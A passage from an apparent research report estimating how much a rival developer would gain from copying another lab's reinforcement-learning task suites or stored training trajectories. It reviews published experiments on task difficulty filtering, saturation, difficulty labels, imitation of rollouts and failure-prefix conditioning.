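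The two kinds of gain favour different rivals. Worn tasks help a rival that is moderately far behind, but they mostly teach it what the owner's model has already learned. To overtake the owner, it would need harder tasks or skills that carry over well to other work. A near-equal rival could start on the owner's newest tasks immediately, so the same theft would threaten the owner's lead more. The rival further behind might still gain an advantage over followers without a copy.

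Substitutes reduce the absolute gain from a copied suite, because that gain is measured against what the rival would have done otherwise. Barber and Denain note that suppliers sell some environments to several developers, so a rival may be able to buy what it would otherwise steal. It may also be able to learn the same skills by imitating a stronger public model. In either case, the copy is worth only the money or time it saves, even if its pass rates suit the rival well.

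The rival also needs enough computing power to use the tasks. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Copying a suite does not narrow that gap. One founder told Barber and Denain that trailing developers tend to be more interested in supervised fine-tuning than in reinforcement learning, partly because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up. Such a rival might get more from the owner's stored trajectories than from its tasks, and the 2% floor would not apply to those trajectories.

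## Experiments on easy, moderate and hard tasks as a model improves

The lag model is based on the assumption that a developer stops using a task once the model being trained passes it 70% of the time. Experiments can test a limit like this by training copies of one model under different rules and then evaluating each copy on unseen questions. A few experiments also record how many tasks still produce mixed groups as a run continues, which is the closest the literature comes to a measured ageing curve.

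### Dropping the unanimous groups

Much of this work builds on *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. The team, led by Qiying Yu, trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on about 17,000 maths questions, with 16 attempts at each. During ordinary training, the number of questions that the model answered correctly all 16 times kept rising, so each batch contained fewer questions it could learn from. The team therefore used dynamic sampling, which keeps drawing questions until the batch has 512 that the model answered correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others.

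Adding dynamic sampling raised the model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%. This was the largest gain from any of the team's five changes to GRPO, but the team added dynamic sampling last, so part of the gain may depend on the other four. Dynamic sampling also drops questions that the model always fails, so the eight points don't measure the effect of removing easy questions alone. The extra sampling hardly slowed the run, because training already had to wait for the longest answers.

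*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling with groups of eight improved the quantity that the algorithm optimises but not the model's accuracy, and used more compute. The paper attributes this to the filter throwing away correct answers and leaving inferior ones to learn from. But the rule in *DAPO* throws away whole groups, so the two experiments may not have tested the same method.

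### Where to set the limits

Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, tried stricter limits. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on NuminaMath, a large collection of maths problems, with 16 attempts per question. The software replaced each question the filter rejected, so every batch had 16 questions that met the limits. The table gives the average score on five maths benchmarks, which was 20.2 before reinforcement learning.

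| Questions kept in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| All | 26.3 |
| All except those solved every time | 24.2 |
| Pass rate below 80% | 24.8 |
| Pass rate below 60% | 25.8 |
| All except those solved every time or never | 27.3 |
| Pass rate between 10% and 90% | 28.4 |
| Pass rate between 20% and 80% | 29.8 |
| Pass rate between 30% and 70% | 30.1 |
| Pass rate between 40% and 60% | 29.9 |

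Dropping the unanimous groups raised the score by one point, and narrowing the band to 30–70% added almost three more. A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, showed the same pattern, scoring 39.6 with no filter, 39.9 without the unanimous groups and 41.8 with the 30–70% band.

Removing only the easy questions did worse than removing nothing. This is odd because a group whose attempts all succeed provides no comparison between right and wrong answers, so replacing it shouldn't reduce what the model can learn. Bae and colleagues attribute the result to balance, since a band of success rates centred on 50% gives the model similar numbers of successes to reinforce and failures to penalise. Chance may also have contributed. One AIME question is worth about 0.7 points on the five-benchmark average, so gaps of a point or two between single models are weak evidence.

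The narrow 40–60% band also made training longer overall, because finding enough questions in that band took many more rollouts. The model did overtake the unfiltered model's best validation score in less than half as many updates.

Bae and colleagues also tried filtering the questions once, before training, to keep those with pass rates of 20–80%. Filtering by the starting model's own pass rates gave a final score of 26.3, the same as no filter. Filtering by the pass rates of a stronger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave 28.4. The owner's difficulty records for a stolen suite are also a stronger model's pass rates. In this experiment, such records helped more than the weaker model's own initial measurements, but less than fresh measurements throughout training, which gave 29.8.

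Zhang and Stratos (2026), in *ReNCE*, set a lower ceiling. Their method splits each group into its best answers and the rest, then trains the model to make the best answers more likely relative to the others. They trained Qwen3-4B on the *DAPO* questions and MATH, with eight attempts per question, and compared two rules. One kept only questions that the model answered correctly at most half the time, and the other dropped only the unanimous groups. The model averaged 63.0 on six maths benchmarks with the 50% ceiling and 58.9 with the looser rule, up from 46.4 before training.

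Under the looser rule, the model improved at first and then got worse. But when Zhang and Stratos applied the same two rules to the *DAPO* algorithm, the scores were 61.5 with the ceiling and 61.8 without it. They suggest that their own method is more sensitive because it explicitly contrasts good and bad answers, and this contrast is weak when nearly all the answers are good. So developers using a GRPO-like algorithm can't assume that tasks with pass rates above 50% will damage training.

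The result for the *DAPO* algorithm also suggests that the upper limit mostly affects how much compute training uses. Under the lag model, retiring tasks at 50% instead of 90% shortens shelf life by about a third, but in the experiment the final score was almost the same.

*ReNCE* also permanently removes a question once the model's success rate on it exceeds 80%. Zhang and Stratos did not test this rule separately, and it can easily remove questions too early. With eight attempts per question, seven successes are enough for removal. A question with a true pass rate of 70% has about a 26% chance of reaching that threshold each time it is sampled, so it would probably be removed after being sampled a few times.

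### How the useful share changes during a run

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) give the clearest figures for a whole run in *EP-GRPO*. They trained a model on MATH with ordinary GRPO and groups of eight, and recorded over 16,882 steps whether each group was unanimous. The unanimous share was 53.6% early in the run, 61.0% in the middle and 61.8% late. The share of useful groups, those that were not unanimous, therefore fell from about 46% to 38%, mostly by the middle of the run.

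This decline is much gentler than it would be if all the tasks had started at the same difficulty, because a mixed pool has hard questions that become useful as the easier ones stop being useful. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) directly observed that, over successive rounds of training, fewer of its questions remained too hard for the model to solve and more began to produce rewards.

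The *EP-GRPO* figures don't separate groups that all succeeded from groups that all failed, so we can't attribute the whole rise to saturation. Another possible cause is a loss of variety in the model's answers. *DAPO* reports that, without a correction, training quickly made some groups' answers nearly identical. Such answers usually get the same score, whether the question is easy or hard.

When a model is weak, most of the unanimous groups can be failures. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) counted unanimous failures and successes over the first 200 steps of training Qwen3-0.6B, again with groups of eight. About 61% of the groups failed every time and only 5% succeeded every time, leaving 34% mixed. Larger models in the same experiment had 44–49% mixed groups, and a larger share of their unanimous groups were successes. A low share of mixed groups early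 in training may therefore mean that a suite has barely begun to wear out.

Tasks can also become useful again. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) trained models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to answer questions by searching for information. It set aside questions on which a model's attempts all succeeded or all failed, and tried them again later. By the end of training, these questions supplied three-quarters of the useful groups of attempts, with similar numbers from those that had been too hard and those that had been too easy.

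A question that was too hard may return because the model has improved. An easy one may return because the model has partly forgotten how to solve it, or because the first result was luck. In either case, permanently removing easy questions after one good group of attempts would discard some that the model can still learn from.

Some pools do stop being useful quickly. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book of training runs on one or a few GPUs, describes a model learning to count objects in computer-generated pictures. The model's accuracy rose from about 78% to 100% in 127 steps, which took roughly an hour, and after that it could learn nothing more about counting from the pool. The pictures were easy for the model from the start, and they all tested one narrow skill.

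In another of Verma's runs, a model with 30 billion parameters went from 1.2% to 29.7% accuracy on validation questions in 20 steps. That is a gain of about 3.6 units on the lag model's scale, where the band from 2% to 70% is 4.7 units wide. The gain may come more from the model learning to use skills it already had than from learning new mathematics. Even so, the run shows that direct training can be far faster than the lag model's monthly rates.

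Verma recommends checking whether a set of tasks suits a model before a long run, by scoring one batch or training for a few dozen steps. If every attempt fails in most groups, the developer should find easier tasks or first train the model on examples. If every attempt succeeds in most groups, the developer should find harder tasks. If many answers in the mixed groups failed only because the grader couldn't read them, the developer should fix the grader first. A rival with a stolen set of tasks could run the same check with little compute, at least when each attempt is short.

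### Repeating the same tasks

No known published study varies only the number of passes through a task set and reports when the gains stop, but the settings of other experiments give some idea of the range. In *EP-GRPO*, the number of wasted tokens suggests that each step used one question. If so, the run made a little over two passes through MATH's 7,500 training questions, and more than a third of the groups were still mixed at the end.

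The ordinary GRPO run that Zhang and Stratos used for comparison lasted longer. It processed 200 batches of 512 questions, or 102,400 groups. If the pool combined the 17,000 *DAPO* questions with the 7,500 from MATH, that was about four passes. The model's score rose from 46.4 before training to 60.3, but Zhang and Stratos chose the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through), so this doesn't show whether the last pass added anything. The stability test in *Arctic-SWE* repeated its tasks the most, with about 200 passes through 160 tasks, but it didn't measure whether the model also improved on other tasks.

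*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by repeating a single question throughout each run. RLVR is reinforcement learning in which a program can check the answer. Ten of the runs used questions from the study's easy set. These questions started with pass rates between 70% and 88%, so a developer who retires questions at a 70% pass rate would already have dropped them. The pass rates on all ten rose to 99%. The model's score on MATH-500, a separate set of test problems, rose from 64.0% to between 65.0% and 68.6%, depending on the run.

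If these runs used the study's usual batch size and lasted as long as the one-question run it charts, each repeated its question more than 7,000 times, with eight attempts each time. The model still learned from the easy questions, and even this much repetition did not make it worse on MATH-500. The gains probably don't reflect much new mathematical knowledge, since a single question contains little of it. They may come from habits such as writing clear solutions or giving the answer in the expected form.

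### Wasted compute, stalled progress and damage

The best-supported drawback of keeping saturated tasks is wasted compute. In the *EP-GRPO* run, unanimous groups used more than 46 million tokens. In the sample-difficulty study, researchers ran Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B 512 times on MATH questions and isolated 190 questions, some of which it always got right and others always wrong. When they trained the model on these questions alone, the learning signal disappeared and only the penalty for drifting from the reference model remained.

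Requiring the same result 512 times is a stricter test of saturation than most developers use. A model that answers a question correctly 99% of the time would get all 512 attempts right only 0.6% of the time. The model would therefore probably still fail occasionally on many questions that look saturated in groups of 16 attempts, the size Kim and colleagues used.

The same study trained three models on questions of different difficulty. It sorted the questions by how often each starting model solved them in eight attempts, and the hard set contained only questions that the model never solved. The scores are averages over five maths benchmarks.

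| Training questions | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.9 | 36.1 | 21.3 |
| Easy | 33.6 | 43.0 | 20.8 |
| Medium | 38.1 | 47.6 | 21.3 |
| Hard | 31.9 | 35.5 | 19.7 |
| All | 37.6 | 46.7 | 20.8 |

For the two Qwen models, the easy questions alone produced about 40% and 65% of the gain from the full set. DeepSeek's model did not improve with any of the sets, so the result may depend on how much useful skill training can still bring out in the starting model. The value of moderate questions is less certain than it appears in the table, because the paper gives two definitions of its medium set, one of which includes the easy questions.

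Progress can also stall while a pool still has plenty of training signal. *Question Begets Question* (2026) trained a model on a fixed pool of AIME problems. The training reward rose from about 0.28 to 0.54, but accuracy on other contests ended at only 12.05%, compared with 9.48% before reinforcement learning. At an average reward of 0.54, the model was still failing often, so a shortage of failures can't explain the stall. The model seems to have learned things about the pool that didn't help elsewhere. *DAPO* similarly reports that the final training reward often has little relation to accuracy on other questions.

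The order of the tasks may matter too. *Question Begets Question* generated 6,000 new problems in rounds that followed the model's progress. Improvement levelled off when the model trained on them in shuffled order, but in the original order accuracy was still rising at the end of the run, from 13.58% after 2,400 updates to 17.08% after 3,000. A developer that looked only at pass rates might miss a stall like this, and a rival that stole the tasks without their order might get less from them.

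Evidence that easy tasks cause damage is much weaker. The decline in *ReNCE* is the clearest case, and it did not occur with the *DAPO* algorithm. The sample-difficulty study examined the models' internal activity and found that easy questions strengthened patterns linked to direct answers and basic calculation while weakening ones linked to deliberate reasoning. The models' answers also became shorter. These changes did not lower the Qwen models' average scores, but a habit of answering quickly could do more harm on a repository bug, where skipping a check can ruin an hour of work.

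Hard questions did more visible damage in these experiments. In one run, the model was rewarded for a lucky guess on a geometry problem that needed several steps, and it learned to skip the working. Over 58 training steps, its average answer shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and its score on MATH-500 fell from 65.0% to 48.4%. A rival that started on tasks far beyond its model's ability could have the same problem, especially if the graders check only the final answer. The owner's heavily used tasks would be safer because the model would earn more of its rewards through sound reasoning.

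### How much applies to long agent tasks

Most of these experiments used open models with fewer than ten billion parameters, which gave a single written answer to each maths question. Bae and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only mathematics. Many of the models come from the Qwen family, and the table above shows how differently another model can respond to the same questions.

The arithmetic for groups whose attempts all pass or all fail applies to any task with a pass/fail score, but each of these wasted groups uses far more compute when the attempts are long. Developers therefore have a stronger reason to retire long tasks early, even when the model could still learn from them.

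A model may learn more from long tasks than from short ones at the same pass rate. A maths question that the model solves nine times in ten may have only one step that sometimes goes wrong. An agent can fail a repository task in many ways, such as misreading the bug report, editing the wrong file or breaking an older feature, so the model could learn more varied lessons from these rare failures. However, a single score at the end gives the algorithm little information about which of the many steps caused the failure.

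Long tasks may also start further from saturation. Verma tried to train a model with 14 billion parameters on bugs that required work across a full repository. Training first collapsed, then stabilized, but the model still didn't learn, and Verma switched to having it learn from a stronger teacher. A model like this is most likely to get its first success on the suite's easiest tasks.

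## Experiments with the same tasks on models of different strength

A rival that copies a suite gets tasks that the owner chose for a different model. Their value to the rival depends on how many are useful for both models, and on what the weaker model can learn from the rest. The experiments below use public tasks, mostly maths questions, rather than a frontier laboratory's private suite, and their open models are mostly far weaker than the leading ones.

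### How far the useful tasks overlap

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) contains the clearest comparison. Skywork, a Chinese developer, prepared about 105,000 maths problems and 13,700 coding problems, then tested two models on them, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 32 billion. Both had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. Each made 16 attempts at every maths problem and eight at every coding problem. Skywork kept a problem for a given model only if that model solved it in some attempts but not all.

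| Model and subject | Always failed | Always solved | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, maths | 21.4% | 32.4% | 46.2% |
| 32 billion, maths | 20.7% | 42.0% | 37.3% |
| 7 billion, code | 28.0% | 24.0% | 48.0% |
| 32 billion, code | 17.1% | 45.4% | 37.6% |

The larger model had fewer useful problems in both subjects because there were more problems that it always solved. The report gives only these shares, but they allow a rough estimate of the overlap. If the problems have the same order of difficulty for both models, as in the lag model, 98% of the maths problems and 71% of the coding problems kept for the larger model are also useful to the smaller one. The smaller model would always fail the other 29% of those coding problems.

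On the same assumption, the larger model always solves 21% of the maths problems and 45% of the coding problems that are useful to the smaller model. If an owner deleted the coding problems that the larger model always solves, a rival with the smaller model would lose nearly half of the coding problems useful to it.

Models don't agree exactly on which problems are hard, and a weaker model can solve some that a stronger one doesn't. *Distributional Clarity* (2026) compared two models of similar size, Qwen2.5-7B and OctoThinker-8B, after reinforcement learning. Each made 256 attempts at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. Qwen, the stronger model, solved 90.9% of the problems that OctoThinker solved at least once, while OctoThinker solved 71.4% of those that Qwen did. With so few problems, one or two can noticeably change these percentages.

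The order of difficulty may vary much more between models for office work than for maths. *KWBench* (2026) tested leading models on 223 knowledge-work tasks, and the best eight passed 113 of them between them. Of those 113 tasks, 44 were passed by only one model and two by all eight. Luck probably explains part of this, since two models that each pass a task 30% of the time will often get different results on a single attempt. Still, a rival should be more careful about relying on the owner's order of difficulty for office tasks.

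Disagreements between models can also expose faulty tasks. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) ran a weak and a strong model 16 times each on the same pool. Its filter removed problems that the weak model consistently solved, and some where the weak model's answer repeatedly matched a recorded answer that was probably wrong. The paper suggests that the weak model may have memorised these errors in earlier training. A rival with the owner's records could look for tasks on which its own weaker model does better than the owner's, and check their graders first.

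### Moving a task set to another model

Developers work hard to fit tasks to a particular model. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) describes one stage of Qwen's training that used fewer than 4,000 questions. Each had to be as hard as possible while staying within the model's ability.

A large public set may also need filtering by difficulty before it is useful. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) trained the smaller of the two models that Skywork tested on DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 maths problems, and the model's rewards barely rose. They rose clearly when it trained on only the problems it had solved in one to four of eight attempts. The rewards came from two different sets of problems, so this doesn't prove that the model got better at unseen ones. *INTELLECT-2* then used the same model's pass rates as a rough guide when choosing tasks for a larger model, also called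 INTELLECT-2.

A successful training recipe can also stop working on a stronger model. DeepScaleR's recipe produced large gains in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but when An, Xie and colleagues applied it to the more advanced Qwen3 models, they got marginal gains and sometimes a decline. A recipe includes training settings as well as tasks, so the tasks may not be the only cause. Their own recipe, POLARIS, starts by measuring the difficulty of the questions. HKUNLP, which published it, recommends a mixture that leans slightly toward hard questions without letting very hard or very easy ones dominate.

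A weaker rival would be moving tasks from a stronger model to a weaker one, which researchers have studied less. The closest study, *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), divided its training problems into five levels of difficulty and trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on each level. Training on the two hardest levels gave both models better results than training on the three easier ones, on test problems of every difficulty. The best training problems for the larger model were therefore also the best for the smaller one. But these models are close in size, and both could presumably solve some of the hardest problems. If a rival is several months behind the owner, its model may hardly ever solve the owner's hardest tasks.

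### Tasks that a weak model almost never solves

Making more attempts at problems with a very low pass rate helps, but with diminishing returns. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) tested this on 160 hard problems, nearly all from a physics collection. Doubling the number of attempts three times in a row multiplied the share of problems solved at least once by 1.67, 1.53 and then 1.39. If every problem had had the same very low pass rate, each doubling would have nearly doubled that share. Allowing longer answers also helped, because the model then finished 53% of its solutions instead of 34%. A model that has never solved a task may therefore be able to solve it, but have been given too few attempts or too little length.

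On agent tasks, a weak model may lack more basic skills, such as writing tool calls in a valid form. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) gave models of several sizes up to 128 attempts at tasks that involved calling software tools or using a simulated online shop. Before post-training, the smallest model never solved the harder example tasks. Afterwards it solved some of them, largely because it had learned such skills. A rival whose model can't write valid tool calls could teach it the form from a few examples and then test the tasks again.

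A model may occasionally solve a question during training and still not learn it. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, trained three small models on maths and tracked the hard questions, those with a starting pass rate below 10%. They called a hard question unlearnable if the model solved it at least once during training but still had a pass rate below 10% at the end. The table gives each group as a share of the hard questions.

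| Model | Learnable | Unlearnable | No success in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.6% | 30.2% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 31.6% | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.2% | 16.7% | 47.2% |

Each model trained three times, and the remaining questions changed groups between runs. The models used different question sets, so the table doesn't show the effect of model size.

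Chen and colleagues tried several remedies on the unlearnable questions. They made four times as many attempts and reused old successes, so that every group of eight contained one correct answer. They also tried groups of 64 attempts, and supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from another model, but nothing closed the gap with the learnable questions. They found that the model often reached its correct answers to unlearnable questions by luck, through bad reasoning. In one example, it calculated the area of an impossible square and still gave the correct volume. Rewarding such an answer teaches the model little that it can use on other questions.

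The problem may come from what the model learned before reinforcement learning. For each hard question, Chen and colleagues calculated the update that a correct answer would produce and compared it with the updates from other questions. Unlearnable questions produced updates that pointed in unusual directions, so progress on other questions did little to help with them. Two versions of Llama with 20 billion tokens of extra training had more similar updates on hard questions than the original did. The experiment didn't test whether those versions then learned the previously unlearnable questions, but it suggests that some of the owner's hard tasks would be of little use to a rival until the rival had a better starting model, however much computing power it used on attempts.

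A mix of easy and hard tasks gives a weak model somewhere to start, and it may become able to solve some of the harder ones as it improves. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) ranked the questions in six datasets by difficulty, using the results of thousands of language models. Training on only easy or only hard questions didn't consistently improve performance across the whole range. The owner's retired tasks would therefore be more than a stopgap for a rival whose model wasn't ready for the newest ones.

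Concentrating on hard tasks also leaves fewer to train on. *QUBRIC* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on open-ended questions, grading the answers against lists of criteria. About 8,000 examples had pass rates from 20% to 50%, and 3,500 had pass rates from 10% to 30%. On a creative writing test, the model scored 34.4 before this training, 39.5 after training on the larger set and 35.1 after training on the smaller, harder set. The smaller number of examples may explain much of the difference. A rival choosing hard tasks from a fixed suite would also have fewer to train on.

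However, when Chen and colleagues trained a model on only the easy and learnable questions, its reasoning on the unlearnable ones did not improve.

### How far to trust the owner's difficulty labels

A stolen suite may include labels that mark each task as easy, hard or never solved. Developers already reuse such labels when they are public. Skywork's dataset includes difficulty scores from the 32-billion-parameter model, and *Structure Over Scale* (2026) used them to select 6,702 hard maths problems. However, difficulty labels can be wrong even for the model used to produce them.

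In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) repeated part of Chen and colleagues' experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B five times on 1,023 questions from MATH, with groups of eight, and tracked its reward on the original lists of easy, learnable and unlearnable questions. For every 100 training steps, the average reward rose by 0.38 on the easy questions, 0.11 on the learnable ones and 0.04 on the unlearnable ones. The model was learning the "unlearnable" questions, but about a third as fast as the learnable ones.

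The list of unlearnable questions was much less stable. Chakma and colleagues gave a trained model 128 attempts at every question and found 292 with a pass rate of 10% or less. They then applied the original rule, which drops a question if there was even one training run in which the model never solved it. This left between 145 and 150 unlearnable questions when they used a single run, but only 74 when they used five. Dropping a question only if the model failed to solve it in all five runs left 228. Adding runs didn't make the original rule more accurate, because each extra run was another chance for a question to be dropped through bad luck.

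The original rule removed 218 questions that seemed impossible because the model had not solved them in training. With 128 more attempts at each, the model solved 116 of them at least once.

Chakma and colleagues also worked out how many attempts it takes to label a question reliably. They measured the agreement between two lists of hard questions as the number of questions on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists made from the same unchanged model, with 32 attempts per question, had an agreement of 0.80. Lists from separately trained models had an agreement of 0.75. Random variation in sampling could therefore account for about four-fifths of the apparent disagreement between training runs.

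| Attempts per question | Expected agreement between two lists |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| 40 | 0.81 |
| 128 | 0.88 |
| 242 | 0.90 |
| 2,111 | 0.95 |

These figures come from a statistical model of how pass rates are spread across the questions. The last two rows extrapolate beyond the 128 attempts used to fit it. To test it, Chakma and colleagues fixed their predictions for 40 and 64 attempts before measuring the results. Both results fell within the predicted ranges and were slightly better than the central estimates. The figures would differ for another model or dataset because they depend on how many questions are close to the cut-off.

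Pooling the attempts makes the list of hard questions more repeatable. A list based on all 128 attempts had an agreement of 0.88 when repeated, compared with 0.79 for a list that split the same attempts into four blocks of 32 and included only questions that counted as hard in every block. The owner's counts of successes and attempts would therefore be more useful to a rival than labels alone, because the rival could combine the counts and see which labels were uncertain.

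The study also weakened the evidence for why some questions are hard to learn. Updates from easy questions had been 2.3 times as similar to each other as updates from unlearnable ones, but the estimates for unlearnable questions were noisier because they relied on far fewer correct answers. With equal numbers of correct answers, the ratio fell to 1.5. Only 28 of the 71 unlearnable questions had enough correct answers for this comparison, and they were the easier ones, so the true ratio for the whole group is uncertain. A shortage of mixed groups also does not fully explain the slow learning, because about 22% of the unlearnable questions produced at least as many updates as the average learnable question and the model still learned them slowly.

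These results come from one very small model and about a thousand maths questions. Chakma and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens, while the original experiment allowed 5,120. The shorter limit matters most for hard questions. They repeated the evaluation with the longer limit, and the list changed no more than it did in an ordinary repeat, but they didn't repeat the training.

Unreliable labels may do little harm to training itself. Chakma and colleagues compared two labelling rules, which removed 5% and 28% of the usable training signal. The resulting models differed by less than one point in accuracy, although the experiment was too small to measure a difference of that size reliably. A rival would mostly need the labels for rough sorting, and they could be good enough for that. It should be more cautious about deleting tasks that were never solved in eight attempts, because a model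 with a true pass rate of 10% on a task fails all eight attempts 43% of the time.

Labels also become outdated during training. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) used simple classifiers to predict a problem's difficulty from a model's internal activity. As the model improved through GRPO, predictions of human ratings became more accurate, while predictions of ratings based on language models' performance became less accurate. Any human estimates of difficulty in the owner's records may therefore stay useful for longer than its pass rates. Imperfect records can still save a rival some work, since filtering by a stronger model's pass rates gave better results than no filter in Bae and colleagues' experiment.

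### Imitating successful attempts

A weak model can also learn from tasks it never solves by imitating a model that solves them. DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 made this the usual approach for small models. According to *Scale or Reason?* (2025), a model that imitated R1 averaged 71.55 across DeepSeek's benchmarks, while one trained only by reinforcement learning averaged 58.45. The gap was much smaller in Mistral's 2025 comparison, with 60.71 for imitation and 58.91 for reinforcement learning.

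*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) later compared imitation with reinforcement learning on the same questions, and all but one of the models improved more with reinforcement learning. The quality of the teacher, the number of examples and the amount of training all affect such comparisons, so neither method is always better.

A model can also learn by imitation first and then by reinforcement learning. *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (2025) collected 3,100 problems in Verilog, a language for designing chips. DeepSeek-R1 had solved them, but general coding models with 7 and 32 billion parameters had failed all five attempts at each. The paper then used these problems for reinforcement learning on another 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned by imitation. It concludes that selecting such hard problems improved the training. Problems that look impossible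 for a weak model may therefore become useful once it has learned from some demonstrations.

In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that a model's saved attempts are valuable. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base by reinforcement learning for 1,000 steps and saved every attempt. They then trained a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate the attempts in their original order, with one update per step. The copy had no access to the rewards and imitated wrong answers as well as right ones. Its scores on four benchmarks still followed those of the reinforcement-learned model throughout training, with average gaps of 0.2 to 1.1 points.

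This works because the model's attempts change as it improves. Late in training, even a wrong answer reflects how the improved model approaches a problem. Training a fresh copy on the 4,096 attempts from the final step alone brought it within one point of the fully trained model on three benchmarks. On a set of logic puzzles, the gap between the two fell from 71.9 points to 0.9. A smaller model trained on school maths needed attempts from the last 50 steps to get similarly close.

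The larger model's saved attempts also helped a weaker model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base. After Sheng and colleagues trained it on them, it did about as well on two maths benchmarks as a copy trained on new answers from the fully trained model. Training on attempts from the last step alone was again enough on these benchmarks, but the resulting model fell behind on two sets of harder contest problems when the scoring allowed many attempts.

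A rival that stole stored trajectories instead of tasks wouldn't need working graders, accurate difficulty labels or a model that sometimes succeeds. It also wouldn't need to copy much, since the last step of the main experiment contained only 0.1% of the saved attempts. An owner that protected its tasks but left recent training logs exposed could therefore still lose much of what the training had achieved.

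The date of each trajectory matters more than the difficulty of its task. When Sheng and colleagues had the model imitate the attempts from latest to earliest, its score on MATH-500 rose from about 57% to 70% during the latest attempts, then fell back to about 57% by the earliest. Shuffling the attempts gave a result in between. A rival should therefore start with the newest trajectories. Training on trajectories from a weaker model might even harm its own. Trajectories also become less useful as the rival's model improves, since it has little left to learn from them once it performs as well as the model that produced them.

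A model trained by imitation can also learn a habit without the skill behind it. *What Outcome RL Buys* trained a model on 210 correct solutions that each began with questions about how to set up the problem. The model learned to ask such questions in 99.5% of its answers, but those answers were correct 2.0% of the time, compared with 2.6% for the few without questions. This risk may be greater in long agent tasks, because a weak model can learn to copy the commands in a stronger model's successful repair without learning how to choose them.

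The rival could also use the stolen tasks with a publicly available teacher model. In on-policy distillation, the student model makes its own attempts and learns from the tokens the teacher would have favored at each step. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) found that questions don't need to fall within a narrow range of difficulty to be useful for this method, although a varied mixture worked better than only very easy or very hard ones. Tasks that were too easy or too hard for the rival's reinforcement learning could therefore still help, if the teacher was good enough and the rival could run it.

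## Experiments in renewing tasks that have become too easy or are too hard

When every attempt at a task gets the same score, the developer can retire the task or change it so that scores differ again. Researchers have tried starting the model partway through a wrong attempt, giving it a hint, ranking attempts that earned equal scores, and generating harder versions of the task. The owner of a suite of tasks, or a rival with a copy, could use these methods to keep it useful for longer.

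### Starting from a wrong attempt

Suppose the model now fixes the calendar bug 98% of the time. In one of its failures, it attributes the bug to the wrong function early on and bases the rest of its repair on that mistake. If the developer starts new attempts just after the mistake, the model has to detect and correct it, which it may do only half the time. The task then produces mixed groups again.

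Kim and colleagues call this failure-prefix conditioning. They tested it on maths questions with a model of 1.5 billion parameters:

1. They sampled 128 answers to each of the 7,500 training questions in MATH. The model got 2,455 questions right every time and failed another 2,147 between one and seven times.
2. For each of those 2,147 questions, they took one wrong answer and cut it off at nine points, from 10% to 90% of its length.
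3. They had the model continue from each cut 32 times, and kept the cut that gave a pass rate closest to 50%.
4. They trained the model with a variant of GRPO on each question followed by its partial wrong answer.

The table gives the average score on five maths benchmarks.

| Training material | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 40.6 |
| All 7,500 MATH questions | 40.9 |
| The 2,147 saturated questions as written | 40.7 |
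| The same 2,147 questions with partial wrong answers | 44.5 |
| 2,147 new questions with pass rates near 50% | 44.0 |
| The 2,898 unsaturated MATH questions | 41.7 |
| Unsaturated questions plus partial wrong answers | 42.3 |

The model learned almost nothing from the saturated questions as written, but with the partial wrong answers they were about as useful as new questions of ideal difficulty. A longer answer limit raised the score for the new questions to 44.4, level with the score for the saturated ones. Adding the unsaturated questions made the result worse. Kim and colleagues suspect this happened because many of them saturated soon after training began and diluted the rest.

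The model also got better at recovering from mistakes. Continuing from the first 30% of a wrong answer lowered its accuracy by 6.5 points, compared with 12 points for the starting model. But continuing from the first 30% of a correct answer raised its accuracy by only 12 points, compared with 20 for the starting model. The trained model had apparently become more likely to abandon correct work as well as mistakes.

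The score peaked after 600 training steps, and 600 more with the same partial answers didn't improve it. When Kim and colleagues collected fresh failures from the improved model and trained on those for 600 steps, the score rose to 45.0. This second round added only 0.5 points, which may be partly chance, compared with 3.9 in the first. The method delays saturation but doesn't prevent it, because it depends on the model still making mistakes. It couldn't be used on the 2,455 questions with no failures in 128 attempts.

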